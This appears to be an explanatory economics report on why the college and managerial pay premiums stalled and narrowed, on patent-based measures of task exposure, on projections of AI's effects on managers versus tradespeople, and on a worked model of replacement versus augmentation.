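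### The plateau after 2000

Since 2000, the raw gap between the weekly earnings of graduates and high school workers has stayed between about 67 and 80 percent. In 2023 it was 75 percent, according to Bengali and colleagues. The number of graduates kept growing. McKay reports that people with at least a bachelor's degree made up 31 percent of the labor force aged 25 and over in 2000 and 45 percent in January 2025. This growth cannot by itself explain why the premium stopped rising, because the supply of graduates also grew steadily in the 1980s, when the premium was rising.

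Bengali and colleagues looked for the change with a version of the supply-and-demand equation used for the earlier period. They divided workers into sixteen groups by age and sex and first fitted the equation to the years 1961 to 1996. Extended to 2023, that version overpredicted the premium by about 25 log points. They then fitted the later years separately and found two differences.

Growth in relative demand for graduates raised the premium by about 2 log points a year before 1997, but by only about half a log point a year afterward. Employers also switched more readily between graduates and high school workers after 1997, as the elasticity of substitution rose from about 2.5 to about 6. A 10 percent increase in graduates relative to other workers lowers the premium by about 4 percent at an elasticity of 2.5, but by less than 2 percent at 6. The growing number of graduates therefore had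 less effect on the premium in the later period. Changes in demand are estimated to have begun lowering the premium around 2010.

This result depends partly on how they define demand. They count the rise in substitutability as a demand effect, although it could also mean that high school workers had become better at jobs that once went to graduates. Their preferred equation also implies that extra graduates raised the premium slightly after 2005, an implausible result to which they give little weight. An equation like this can fit almost any past data if it has enough flexible terms.

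Job advertisements provide a more independent check. The ratio of online postings that required a degree to those that did not fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 in 2020. Restaurants and warehouses moving their advertising online could explain part of that fall, but the fall is in the same direction as the wage estimates.

None of this explains why demand for graduates slowed. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) suggest that the cause was a slower flow of new technologies. In their theory, graduates' advantage is that they learn unfamiliar tools faster. As a technology ages, it becomes standardized, manuals and courses appear, and people without degrees learn to use it. The graduate premium therefore depends on how many of the technologies in use are new. A burst of invention raises the premium for decades, and the premium gradually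 falls as the inventions age, even if no individual technology favors graduates more than earlier ones did.

Researchers searched American patents for two-word technical phrases that were not in common use before 1930 and matched them to Wikipedia entries on technologies. They dated each technology to the year when patents mentioning it rose sharply, then looked for the same phrases in 300 million job postings from 2010 to 2023. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) reports the main results for 6,259 technologies. The share of jobs involving a technology that require a degree falls from 57 percent when the technology emerges to 34 percent after 80 years. Between 25 and 30 such technologies emerged each year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s.

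Tradespeople now work with many of the older technologies. *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), an earlier draft by Hassan and colleagues, lists the technology with the most patents for most years since 1931. The entry for 1942 is the manual transmission, which mechanics now routinely work on, and the one for 2003 is the solar panel, which electricians and roofers install.

The education figures are indirect. According to the draft, few postings state a degree requirement in usable form, so the researchers gave each posting the share of graduates in its occupation in 2010. A posting for a paralegal counted as 45 percent graduate, whatever the employer asked for. Their main comparison is also between old and new technologies in the same fourteen years, because nobody has job postings that follow one technology for 80 years. When they tracked individual technologies within those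 years, they again found that demand moved toward workers without degrees.

In Hassan and colleagues' model, with the number of graduates held fixed, the surge in invention raises the college premium by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, after which the premium flattens. The actual premium followed a similar path, but the number of graduates grew. In the 2025 draft, they estimate that this growth alone would have cut the premium by 80 log points, so total demand for graduates must have risen by about 105 log points to produce the actual increase. The pace of invention explains about a quarter of that rise in demand. The rest is unexplained and could include automation, cheaper equipment or anything else that favored graduates.

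A related study of new kinds of work, summarized by NBER, supports the idea that such premiums fade. Autor and three co-authors compared job titles that first appeared in census lists in different decades. Compared with similar workers in older jobs, workers in titles from 2000 to 2018 earned 4.7 log points more, while those in titles from the 1970s earned slightly less.

*The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* uses a model to attribute the ups and downs of the college premium since 1940 mainly to changes in how productive workers at each education level were, and much less to changes in what employers paid for a given amount of skill. On this view, the premium can stay flat even when the abilities of workers with and without degrees change greatly. All three explanations concern degrees, which limits their use for comparing managers with electricians.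 For example, an experienced manager may gain from a slowdown that hurts a new graduate.

### The pandemic years

Low-paid workers' wages rose quickly after 2020. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found that this growth lowered the college wage premium and reversed around a third of the rise since about 1980 in the log wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They attribute the growth to competition between employers. After the first wave of layoffs, restaurants, shops and warehouses were short of staff, and workers could leave a low-paying employer for a better one. The gains were largest among young workers without college education who changed jobs, and low wages rose more in states with tighter labor markets. Workers also became more likely to quit over low pay than before the pandemic.

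Bengali and colleagues, by contrast, found that the college premium rose slightly after the pandemic. They calculated weekly pay from annual earnings, whereas Autor and colleagues used hourly pay from monthly surveys. Bengali and colleagues also measured the premium only among full-time workers aged 25 to 64, which leaves out many of the young people who gained most. Pay gaps can narrow at the bottom while the gap between full-time graduates and full-time high school workers stays stable.

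The gains at the bottom have mostly lasted. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, which uses data through November 2025, shows that low wages were still much higher relative to median and top wages than in 2019. The narrowing was larger after adjusting for workers' age, education and sex, so it did not come from low-paid people leaving the workforce. Dube's *Inflation inequality meets wage compression* reports that the real wage at the 10th percentile grew about 15 percent between 2019 and 2024, more than in the previous forty years combined.

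Wage growth at the bottom then stopped. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that the 10th-percentile wage fell 0.3 percent after inflation in 2025, to $14.56 an hour, as hiring slowed and unemployment rose. *The K-shaped economy has come for your wages* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that by November 2025 low-income workers' raises were the weakest in a decade. On the institute's figures, the log gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 0.31 from 1979 to 2019, then fell by 0.07 by 2025. That fall reversed between a fifth and a quarter of the rise, less than the third that Autor and colleagues estimated, though the institute does not adjust for changes in who is working.

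Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, found that pay rose in low-wage jobs, but the increases did not change the structures that produce unequal pay, such as the concentration of low-paid occupations in low-paying firms. If so, the gains depend heavily on employers' need for staff, and a long slump could erase them.

### What was narrowing before generative AI

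Several pay gaps had already stopped growing or begun to shrink when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengali and colleagues estimate that demand for graduates had been weakening for about a decade by then, and Bengali told McKay that the pattern should not be attributed specifically to AI. Attributing a fall in the premium after 2022 to AI would require evidence that it fell faster than this earlier trend would predict.

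Low-paid workers had also started to catch up before the pandemic. Between 2014 and 2019 the real wage at the 10th percentile rose 13 percent, compared with 10 percent at the median and 12 percent at the 90th percentile.

By 2022, managers' pay had fallen somewhat relative to the typical worker's. Their median weekly pay that year was $1,658, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation*. That was 1.57 times the median for all full-time employees, down from 1.63 times in 2000 and 1.68 times in 2006. Managers earned 2.67 times as much as food service workers in 2022, down from 3.04 times in 2006.

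Part of this may reflect a change in who is called a manager. The number of full-time managers grew by half between 2000 and 2022, while the full-time workforce grew by 17 percent, so the typical manager may have become less senior. Pay also varies widely among managers. In 2022 the median chief executive earned $2,701 a week, while the median food service manager earned $926, less than the typical full-time employee.

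The pay gap between managers and the skilled trades probably narrowed much less after 2019 than the gap between managers and cleaners. Plumbers' median annual pay of $63,800 in May 2025 equals $30.67 an hour, close to the 60th percentile of all hourly wages, and a typical manager is somewhere near the 80th. Between 2019 and 2024, real wages grew 0.9 percent a year at the 60th percentile and 0.8 percent at the 80th, compared with 2.4 percent at the 10th.

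## Patents matched to jobs over two centuries

To tell how much of a change in the pay gap between managers and craftsmen came from machines, researchers need a measure of which jobs machines took over, as well as pay records. Liu and colleagues built one for American occupations by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of people's work from 1850 onward. They then checked whether the jobs that new inventions most resembled grew or shrank. Their results cover employment in each occupation, which the census counted long before it recorded earnings.

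### From patent text to exposure

First, a language model briefly summarized about 12 million patents issued between 1836 and 2024. Each summary covered what the invention did, what was new about it and how producers could use it.

Describing the jobs was harder, because the first official dictionary of American occupations dates from 1939. The researchers asked a second model with web search to list the daily tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. It produced 84,393 tasks, about 14 for each occupation in each decade. The list for airplane mechanics in 1950 includes inspecting engines for wear, changing oil and diagnosing hydraulic failures.

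Another program converted each patent summary and each task into a string of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard formula scores how close any two strings are. A task counts as exposed to a patent if their score is in the top 5 percent for all pairs of patents and tasks from that period. The task's exposure is the share of all patents issued over the next ten or twenty years that it is exposed to. If inventors receive 400,000 patents in a decade and 30,000 of them match "inspect engines for wear", that task's exposure is 0.075.

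The cutoff is reset for each decade because vocabulary changes. The measure therefore shows which jobs a decade's patents matched most closely, but not whether that decade was unusually inventive.

Many of the matches are sensible. The automatic telephone exchange matches telephone operators. A cylinder machine for making window glass matches glassworkers, and glassblowers' wages fell by 40 percent when factories adopted it. Other matches look wrong. The closest job to a spindle for cotton-picking machines is textile weaver, although those machines did farm work. A close match also doesn't show that an invention replaced anyone. One patent matches airplane mechanics' task of diagnosing hydraulic faults, and it may instead have given them a better tool. Liu and colleagues rely on the employment data to show whether inventions more often replaced workers or helped them.

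The economist William Kerr, who commented on the paper when Brookings published it, worried that a modern language model could project today's idea of a job back onto 1880. The researchers had compared the generated lists with official ones from 1939, 1977 and 2010 and found them similar. However, the 2010 lists were so close that the model had probably found the official ones online, so they are a weak test of how it performs without them. Two other language models gave similar results for the years after 1910 but weaker ones for earlier decades. Census job categories were also less consistent before 1910, so most of the analysis starts in that year.

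### Average exposure and its concentration

Each occupation gets two statistics. If it has J tasks and e_j is the exposure of task j, then

mean exposure = (1/J) × Σ e_j

concentration = (1/J) × Σ (e_j − mean exposure)²

Mean exposure is the average exposure of a job's tasks, and concentration is the variance, which measures how unevenly exposure is spread among them. Suppose two jobs have four tasks each. Every task in the first job has an exposure of 0.05, while one task in the second has an exposure of 0.20 and the rest have none. Both jobs have a mean exposure of 0.05, but concentration is zero in the first and 0.0075 in the second.

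When machines get better at everything a worker does, the worker has no safer task to move to. The automatic exchange, for example, did nearly everything a telephone operator did. If machines get better at only one of a job's four tasks, the worker can hand that task to the machine and spend the time on the other three, which also become more valuable if the job needs all four done. Software that files expense reports, for instance, leaves an academic economist more time for research.

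Higher mean exposure does not have to reduce employment. When a machine makes a job's output cheaper, employers may want more of it. In the researchers' model, exposure reduces employment only if employers replace workers with machines more readily than they increase their use of the job's output as it gets cheaper. To see which effect was larger, they estimated

ln(N_later / N_now) = b × mean exposure + c × concentration + controls

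where N is the number of people in the occupation and the controls include the decade and the occupation's size.

Between 1850 and 2020, employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher. At the same mean exposure, it grew 6 to 7 points more in occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. These effects are large, but they explain little of the variation between occupations, whose ten-year growth rates have a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points. The effects keep growing for about five decades after the patents appear, so data from the first decade after a new technology arrives may miss most of its effect.

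Christina Patterson, the other economist whose comments Brookings printed, questioned what the second statistic measures. The language model lists roughly ten to fifteen tasks for almost every job, from dentist to tollbooth operator. For a telephone operator in the 1920s, it divided the central task of connecting calls into steps such as plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. The automatic exchange would match many of these steps, so exposure would look widely spread even though the machine had eliminated one core task. High concentration may then mostly identify jobs in which machines took over only minor tasks. Employment in those jobs would hold up better even if no worker switched to other tasks.

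Whether a manager is safe when AI takes over part of the job depends on which explanation is right. If workers shift their effort to other tasks, a manager who no longer writes reports can spend more time supervising people. If Patterson is right, managers are safe only while AI does not take over their core tasks. Schmidt, one of the paper's authors, replied that important tasks tend to appear several times in the lists, which gives them extra weight. Papanikolaou, another author, said related research using official importance ratings had produced similar results. Patterson's explanation is still possible, because neither reply tests whether workers changed how they spent their time.

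### Breakthroughs in neighboring fields

Inventors might design machines for a trade because young people were already leaving it and employers would pay to replace them. The trade would then have high exposure and falling employment even if the machines had no effect. To address this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that shifts exposure for reasons unrelated to the workers.

Their instrument uses breakthroughs in other fields. For each class of patents, they counted the breakthrough patents in other classes from 5 to 20 years earlier, giving more weight to classes whose patents read alike. From this they predicted how many patents the class would produce. Breakthroughs in information storage, for example, predicted a rise in computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and breakthroughs in railways predicted more patents for vehicles in general around 1900. The previous decade's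 patents showed how often each class matched each task. The predicted exposure of task j is then

Z_j = Σ (share of class c's earlier patents that matched task j) × (predicted share of new patents in class c)

where the sum runs over all classes of patents. If earlier computing patents often matched bookkeeping tasks, a surge in storage technology raises bookkeepers' predicted exposure, whatever was happening to the supply of bookkeepers.

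With the instrument, the estimated ten-year effect of mean exposure is −13.5 points, compared with −13.2 without it. Inventors' response to shrinking trades therefore probably does not explain the result. The method assumes that breakthroughs in one field have no other connection to the jobs affected by the next field. A railway boom could break that assumption by both encouraging railway inventions and changing how many drivers employers needed.

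Other checks reduced the estimate more. Manual jobs were more exposed than others, and they were also shrinking for other reasons, such as imports and changes in what people bought. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much of each job was manual or cognitive, the ten-year effect fell from 13 points to about 7. With the same controls, the twenty-year effect estimated without the instrument was no longer clearly different from zero. Comparing only occupations in the same industry and decade, from 1910 on, gave an effect of about 8 points. A sizable part of the original estimate may therefore come from the general decline of manual work.

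### Manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks

According to NBER, manual tasks accounted for roughly 88 percent of matches between patents and tasks in 1850 and 60 percent in 2010. The cognitive share rose from about 8 to 36 percent over the same period, and most of the recent growth came from software and other information technology. Interpersonal tasks made up only about 5 percent in 2010.

The researchers estimated how each type of exposure affected employment. The table gives the ten-year coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses. A coefficient less than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero. These figures use a different scale from the 11 to 13 points above, so their signs matter more than their sizes.

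| Exposed tasks | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | −1.77 (0.40) | −2.57 (0.33) |
| Cognitive | 5.29 (1.50) | −1.31 (0.63) |
| Interpersonal | −1.07 (2.75) | 0.69 (4.17) |

Jobs with more exposed manual tasks lost employment in both periods. Jobs with more exposed cognitive tasks gained employment in the first period and lost it in the second. Before 1960, the typical office invention was a tool like the calculating machine, which helped accountants prepare financial statements. Later software could do some office tasks by itself.

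The evidence that cognitive exposure reduces employment is weaker than the evidence for manual exposure. The later coefficient is only about twice its standard error, and the estimate is even less certain over twenty years. For interpersonal tasks, the standard errors are so large that the effect could be substantial in either direction. Inventors rarely produced anything that resembled these tasks, so there is little evidence of how such inventions affect employment. This is a serious gap in any forecast about managers, because much of their work is interpersonal.

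From 1910 to 2020, employment of managers, professionals and technicians grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than employment in production, transportation and construction, which the researchers call middle-skill jobs. They estimate that exposure to new technology accounts for 0.9 points of that difference, or 43 percent. After 1980 the contribution was 1.4 points, or about two-thirds.

Between 1910 and 1960, technology explains only about a quarter of this difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that growth in schooling, which narrowed pay gaps in those decades, explains some of the rest. Employment in educated jobs grew fastest while their pay lead over manual jobs was shrinking, so employment forecasts are an unreliable guide to pay.

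Exposure hurt older workers the most. Over ten years, mean exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 points less employment growth among people who started the decade aged 46 to 65, but only about 2 points less among those aged 16 to 25. After adjusting for concentration, the two groups' losses are similar over ten years, but older workers lose about twice as much over twenty. The researchers attribute this to older workers' skills being tied to older technologies. They expect younger workers to cope better with AI for the same reason, contrary to the common worry about entry-level office jobs.

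### The projection for AI

To project the effects of AI, the researchers put the historical estimates into their model and added assumptions about what AI can do and what it will cost. In their main version, AI can fully do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. It can partly do cognitive tasks that take one to five years, which get half the price cut. It cannot do cognitive tasks that take longer, or any manual or interpersonal tasks. The researchers used a language model to sort the tasks, and about a third were exposed.

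In the model, the price of AI falls by 14 percent a year for ten years, the same rate at which computer hardware prices fell between 1984 and 2015. AI ends up at less than a quarter of its starting price. The elasticity of substitution between AI and workers within a task is 4.63, so employers switch very readily to whichever becomes cheaper. This value comes from the historical estimates of mean exposure and concentration. AI also creates some new products in the model, based on how many AI patents each industry produces.

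The table shows the projected annual change in employment relative to middle-skill jobs. The last column replaces the main assumptions about AI's abilities with task ratings from Eloundou and others (2024).

| Group | Main version | No new products | Eloundou ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.59% | −0.70% | −1.05% |
| Clerks and technicians | −0.85% | −0.95% | −1.12% |
| Sales and professional jobs | −0.29% | −0.42% | −0.82% |

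These projections cover employment and do not directly measure wages. In the main version, the number of managers would fall by about 6 percent over ten years relative to the number of middle-skill workers. Among the exposed groups, clerks and technicians would lose nearly three times as much as sales and professional workers. One likely reason is that more professional tasks take years to learn, and the main version protects those tasks. The difference is much smaller with the Eloundou ratings, which do not depend on training time.

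All of the figures are relative, so middle-skill jobs could also shrink, only more slowly. Seegmiller, one of the paper's authors, made this point in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), which forecasts that blue-collar jobs will make up a larger share of the jobs that remain, whether or not their number grows. Seegmiller also called the predictions "painting with a broad brush". The middle-skill group combines construction trades with truck drivers and assembly workers, so it is a loose stand-in for electricians and plumbers.

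The projection also covers only the effect of AI. Since 1980, technology as a whole has favored managers, professionals and technicians over middle-skill workers by 1.4 points a year. If other inventions kept doing so at that rate, an AI effect of −0.59 points would slow the shift toward management without reversing it. It is uncertain whether they will, because many of the inventions since 1980 were software.

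The result depends most on the assumption that AI replaces cognitive work. If AI worked like the calculating machines of the 1930s, greater exposure would be associated with more office employment, as it was before 1960. Liu and colleagues consider it highly speculative that AI will add to workers' skills. The historical estimates offer some support for their choice, because cognitive exposure has been associated with falling employment since the 1960s. But the 4.63 figure is based on all kinds of technology since 1910, most of it aimed at manual tasks, and nobody has shown that employers will replace managers with AI as readily as they replaced weavers with looms.

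Kerr doubted the other half of the assumption, that AI will do no manual work, because companies are investing heavily in AI that controls robots and vehicles. Kerr agreed that if AI did only cognitive work, its effects would be concentrated among better-paid jobs, but said that "all bets are off" once robots are included. Kerr also pointed out that task lists can badly miss a technology's largest effect. In the mid-2000s, a forecaster could have listed navigation and payments as tasks for smartphones without foreseeing that ride-hailing would change more jobs than either.

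Another participant in the discussion, Michèle Tertilt, was surprised that the model projected a relative decline in jobs held mostly by women, since nurses, teachers and childcare workers seem hard to automate. AI might take over only a few hours of their week, but the method gives each task equal weight, however long it takes. Papanikolaou replied that the result came from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work. Equal weights could distort the managers' figure in the same way. If a manager spends most of the week in meetings and AI can do six of the fourteen listed tasks, the model treats 43 percent of the job as exposed, even if those six take only one morning a week.

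The model also leaves out new tasks that AI may create, and it covers only income from work. If a small number of people own most of the AI, total incomes could become more unequal even as pay gaps between jobs narrow.

### From lost tasks to lower wages

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo sorted American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. A group lost many tasks if its members had specialized in routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. They found that automation accounted for between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in pay differences between groups over four decades. This figure leaves out growing inequality among similar workers.

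*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) updates this analysis, comparing wage growth across the same kind of groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups, and its members worked 8.2 percent fewer hours per person. A group that gained 10 percent in new tasks had 8.5 percent higher relative wages and 26 percent more hours. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in pay between groups. Technologies that simply made skilled workers more productive explain no more than a few percentage points. The AI projection assumes there will be no new tasks, so it leaves out an effect that was large in this period.

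Automation can raise everyone's pay by making the whole economy more productive, but these estimates cannot detect that because they only compare groups of workers. The simple estimates also do not fully capture what happens when displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs. Because workers are grouped by education, age and background rather than occupation, electricians and assembly workers can fall into the same group, even though machines took far more of the assembly workers' tasks.

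In Acemoglu and colleagues' results, an 8.2 percent fall in hours went with a 12 percent fall in relative wages. If that ratio also held for AI, the projected fall of 0.59 percent a year in managers' relative employment would go with a fall of roughly 0.9 percent a year in their relative pay. Liu and colleagues' model assumes that workers move between jobs less readily in response to pay, with an elasticity of 0.42, which implies a fall of about 1.4 percent a year. After ten years at these rates, a manager who now earns 50 percent more than a middle-skill worker would earn between 30 and 38 percent more.

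This calculation assumes that the supply of people qualified for each job stays the same. The gap would narrow less if many young people trained as electricians instead of going into office work, and it could narrow more if training stayed scarce and displaced clerks competed for management jobs.

The pay of individual workers can also differ from the average for their occupation. Kerr cited Swedish data showing that people whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter between 1986 and 2013 had career earnings about 5 percent lower than similar workers, and about 10 percent lower if they had started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale. A manager who leaves a shrinking occupation for a lower-paid job is no longer counted in managers' average pay, so the official pay gap can understate the earnings lost by people AI displaces.

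## The theoretical case for and against narrower gaps

The idea that computers would favor manual workers is older than generative AI. The economist Paul Krugman argued for it in *White Collars Turn Blue*, a 1996 essay in The New York Times Magazine written as if in 2096. Popular forecasts at the time were that the best jobs would go to "symbolic analysts", a term that Robert Reich, then the US labor secretary, had coined for people who work with words, figures and designs. In Krugman's imagined future, computers and cheaper foreign workers have taken over much of this work, and college enrollment has fallen by almost two-thirds. Jobs that need six to twelve months of training, such as carpentry, pay nearly as much as jobs for people with master's degrees and more than those for people with doctorates.

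Krugman's main argument was that abundant things become cheap. American farms became so productive that the country needed hardly any farmers, and Krugman expected the same to happen to people who process information. Office work can also be sent abroad electronically, while a leaking pipe has to be fixed where it is. Krugman thought that dealing with the physical world takes common sense, which computers lacked, so there would still be no robot plumbers in the 2090s.

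Thirty years later, the forecast has a mixed record. In 1996, firms were laying off graduates while skilled machinists were in demand, and Krugman took this as a sign that the graduate premium had stopped rising. The premium kept rising until about 2000 and then leveled off instead of collapsing. Krugman also assumed that computers would do only simple information processing. Generative AI also learns unwritten rules, which extends his argument to much more office work, but it might eventually learn a plumber's unspoken skills too.

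In *Technology, Capital and Skills* (June 2026), Krugman was more skeptical of some extreme scenarios than he had been a few months earlier, but increasingly concerned about how AI will affect pay for many traditionally valuable skills.

### Moravec's paradox

Krugman's remark about robot plumbers is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than formal reasoning, although people find them easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in the 1980s. The first electronic computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, while early robot arms took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks.

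Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, explained the difference by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors needed good sight and movement to survive, whereas long arithmetic is a recent and awkward use of the brain. To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, or more than a billion a second. Moravec scaled this up by weight to the whole brain, which he called a risky extrapolation, and got about 100 trillion instructions a second. This implied that computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak to match a brain.

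From this, Moravec concluded that people would still do construction, repair and cleaning after computers had taken over most information work. Krugman's forecast depends on this order of events. But Moravec believed people's advantage in physical work was temporary. He expected computers to close the gap in two or three decades, and thought robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010. No such robots had arrived by then, so even someone who accepts the paradox cannot use it to predict how long the trades will be protected.

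Other researchers doubt that Moravec's paradox is a law. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people tells us little about its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it describes what AI researchers choose to work on. They have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for machines, so the famous examples are mostly tasks on which people and machines differ.

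If Narayanan is right, the best evidence for the trades is that language models are currently far ahead of robots, along with practical obstacles such as the differences between old houses. That may be enough to forecast wages for the next five years, but it is much weaker support for a 20-year-old choosing a forty-year career.

### A worked example

Even if AI never does any physical work, the pay gap could still widen. A small model shows why. Suppose the economy combines cognitive input C and manual input M to make output Y, with an elasticity of substitution of 2:

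Y = (0.6 × √C + 0.4 × √M)²

If employers pay for each unit of input what one more unit would add to output, then

pay per unit of C = 0.6 × √(Y / C)

pay per unit of M = 0.4 × √(Y / M)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the ratio of cognitive to manual pay, 1.5 × √(M / C). At the start, C and M are both 1, so output is 1, cognitive workers earn 0.60 and manual workers earn 0.40. The ratio is then 1.5, the same as between a manager earning $90,000 and an electrician earning $60,000.

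Now suppose AI does cognitive work by itself, as much as all the office workers do. C doubles to 2, and √Y = 0.6 × √2 + 0.4 = 1.249. Manual pay rises 25 percent, to 0.4 × 1.249 = 0.50, because each hour of manual work now has more cognitive work to go with it. Cognitive pay falls 12 percent, to 0.6 × 1.249 / √2 = 0.53, because office workers now compete with AI. The ratio of cognitive to manual pay is 1.5 × √(1/2) = 1.06.

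Suppose a fifth of the office workers then move into manual jobs. The remaining office workers supply 0.8 and AI supplies 1, so C is 1.8 and M is 1.2. The ratio goes back up to 1.5 × √(1.2 / 1.8) = 1.22. Manual pay is 0.4 × 1.243 / √1.2 = 0.454, so the manual workers' gain shrinks to 13 percent.

Finally, suppose AI can't do anything by itself but doubles what each office worker produces. C is 2 again, so output is the same as in the replacement case and manual pay rises by the same 25 percent. But each office worker now supplies two units at 0.53 each and earns 1.06, 77 percent more than before. The ratio of office to manual pay rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × √2 = 2.12.

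| Case | C | M | Pay ratio | Manual pay | Cognitive pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | – | – |
| AI replaces office workers | 2 | 1 | 1.06 | +25% | −12% |
| A fifth of them then move to manual work | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.22 | +13% | −7% |
| AI doubles each office worker's output | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | +25% | +77% |

Before anyone changes jobs, an electrician gets the same raise whether AI replaces office workers or augments them. But the pay gap narrows if AI replaces office workers, because AI's owners are paid for the extra cognitive work, and widens if AI augments them, because the office workers are paid for it. A forecast that manual pay will rise is therefore not enough to predict which way the gap will move.

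Real AI systems both make office workers more productive and do some cognitive work on their own. In this model, if AI makes office workers 50 percent more productive, the pay gap narrows only if AI also does, on its own, more than 50 percent as much cognitive work as those workers do now. If it makes them 20 percent more productive, the threshold is 20 percent.

The ratio also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Replacement changes the ratio to 1.5 × (1/2)^(1/σ), and augmentation changes it to 1.5 × 2^((σ−1)/σ).

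| Elasticity of substitution | Ratio if AI replaces | Ratio if AI augments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 2.67 |

Augmentation widens the gap only when the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Bengali and colleagues estimated it at about 6 for graduates and high school workers since 1997. Those groups differ from cognitive and manual workers, but if the elasticity for cognitive and manual workers were also that high, replacement would narrow the gap by less than the worked example suggests. Economists who simulate AI's effects on wages estimate these elasticities for many kinds of work at once.

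### Physical work as a bottleneck

Krugman's comparison with farming holds only if the elasticity is low. Farming shrank as a share of the economy because people bought little more food as it became cheaper. In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, employers buy so much more cognitive input that its share of total spending rises from 60 to 68 percent, even though each unit costs less. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share falls to 43 percent and manual pay more than doubles. Output can then never exceed 2.5 times its starting level, however much AI is available, because all production needs some manual work. People mean this limit when they predict that physical work will become the bottleneck.

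On a single building site the elasticity is surely low. Software might design, price and schedule ten times as many kitchen renovations, but an electrician would still have to wire each one. Across the whole economy it is probably higher, because customers can instead buy things that need little manual work, such as software or online advice. The bottleneck argument is therefore more convincing for a building contractor short of electricians than for manual workers in general.

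Some of today's demand for tradespeople may also be temporary. Axios noted that the AI boom needs them to build data centers, but that this demand may drop once companies have built enough.

Customers also need money to pay for the work. In the worked example, replacing office workers with AI raises output by 56 percent but workers' combined pay by only 3 percent, and the owners of AI receive about a third of all income. After a fifth of the office workers move to manual jobs, workers' combined pay is 1 percent lower than at the start. As Krugman recalls, the economist David Ricardo concluded in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers in this way.

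The model assumes that people spend all their income and that AI's owners buy the same things as everyone else. If the owners save more of their income or buy land, fewer households may be able to afford a new kitchen. In February 2026, the financial newsletter Citrini Research imagined an extreme case, which Quartz describes. In Citrini's fictional memo from June 2028, AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2 percent and the stock market is 38 percent below its peak. Economist Writing Every Day's *Learn to Ode 2026* (2026) replies that legal liability, lack of trust and difficulty coordinating changes will slow automation, and that AI is more likely to complement workers in many areas.

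Citrini's story is a thought experiment, so its numbers are not evidence of how likely a slump is. But a slump like the one it describes would hurt some trades more than others. A household that loses an office salary can put off a renovation but has to fix a burst pipe, so a plumber who does repairs would be safer than a carpenter who fits kitchens.

### Crowding and licenses

In the worked example, nobody would move to manual work for the money, because office workers still earn 6 percent more than manual workers even after AI replaces some of them. The fifth who move must be people who have lost their jobs and can't find other office work, and their pay drops by 24 percent, from 0.60 to 0.45. Manual work pays better only once AI has raised C above 2.25 times M. Past that point, people might retrain by choice, and many more might move.

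Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that the government should subsidize AI until office workers start to consider manual jobs, then tax AI and subsidize manual work. They assume that more AI lowers the cognitive wage premium, so their results are not evidence that it will. They also assume that more traditional machinery raises the premium. If so, continued spending on that machinery would offset some of AI's effect.

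Licensing could protect the trades from crowding for some years. Most American states license electricians and plumbers, and require years of supervised work before granting a license. A laid-off payroll manager of 45 would have to live on an apprentice's wage, and contractors can train only as many apprentices as their experienced workers have time to supervise. Carpenters and painters generally need no personal license, so displaced office workers would probably crowd into those trades first. For similar reasons, clerks displaced by computers went into cleaning rather than electrical work.

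Licensing does less to limit people just entering the workforce. School leavers who would have studied accounting can start apprenticeships instead, and within four or five years they are competing with today's electricians. The trades' gains from AI would be largest in the first few years and shrink as these apprentices qualified, unless licensing boards or contractors restricted the number of apprentices.

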